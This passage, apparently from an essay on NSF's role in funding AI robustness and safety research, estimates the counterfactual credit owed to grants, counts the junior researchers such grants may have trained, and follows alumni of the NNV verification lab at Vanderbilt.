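A funder's counterfactual credit usually lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that without NSF, DeepXplore had a 25% chance of never existing, a 25% chance of appearing a year later, and a 50% chance of being unaffected. If a year's delay reduces the paper's value by a fifth, NSF's credit is 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.30. Nobody knows the real probabilities. The funders' credits also need not add up to 1. If the project needed all three funders, each gets full credit, but if any one of them could have paid for everything,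 none gets any.

NSF's money probably made more difference in the early years. Berkeley researchers were attacking spam filters with NSF support about a decade before DARPA announced either program, while after 2019 a researcher whom NSF turned down had a better chance of finding money elsewhere. But the Air Force also supported the center behind the spam filter work, so NSF's effect is hard to isolate even in that early case. Some important results, such as Reluplex, appeared without acknowledged NSF support.

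### The researchers the grants trained

Defenders of steady academic funding can argue that its main benefit is the researchers it trains. A small SaTC award provided up to about $167,000 a year and normally supported at least one student or postdoctoral researcher. If CISE's roughly $20 million a year for robustness had all gone to projects of that size, it would have supported about 120 junior researchers at a time, more than the 110 or so people in the 2019 roundup of dedicated safety research. Because the spending estimate is uncertain, the true number of junior researchers could easily be half or one and a half times as large.

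By early 2024, at least six former students and researchers from Johnson's laboratory at Vanderbilt, which develops the NNV verifier, had become professors. One of them, Weiming Xiang, had won an NSF CAREER award, and another, Luan Nguyen, had won an NSF grant for new researchers. Other former members had gone to Google, Meta, MathWorks and Visa. NSF deserves only part of the credit for these careers, because DARPA, the National Security Agency, the Air Force, the Navy and Toyota also funded the laboratory, and two of its students held Defense Department fellowships.

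People in the safety community disagree about the quality of the training. *The role of academia in AI safety*, a forum post in favor of university research, argues that publishing papers gives researchers the quick feedback they need and that universities provide mentors. Buck, replying to Leech, had the impression that most academic safety researchers have advisers without much insight into long-term alignment. Both could be right, because a student who learns to break defenses or prove properties of controllers gains skills that an AI company can use, even if nobody in the department thinks about alignment.

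Successful careers are also weak evidence that NSF's money made a difference, because talented students might have found other support or learned the same skills on another project. A fair comparison with the students of declined applicants would have to include those who left the field.

The effect on NSF is easier to trace. Johnson co-led a workshop on safe and trustworthy AI that contributed to the creation of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Both Johnson's laboratory and Prabhakar, one of the call's program directors, had received NSF money for verification. When NSF and its philanthropic partners decided to fund AI safety explicitly, they could draw on people who already knew the technical problems, partly because NSF had been funding that research under other names.
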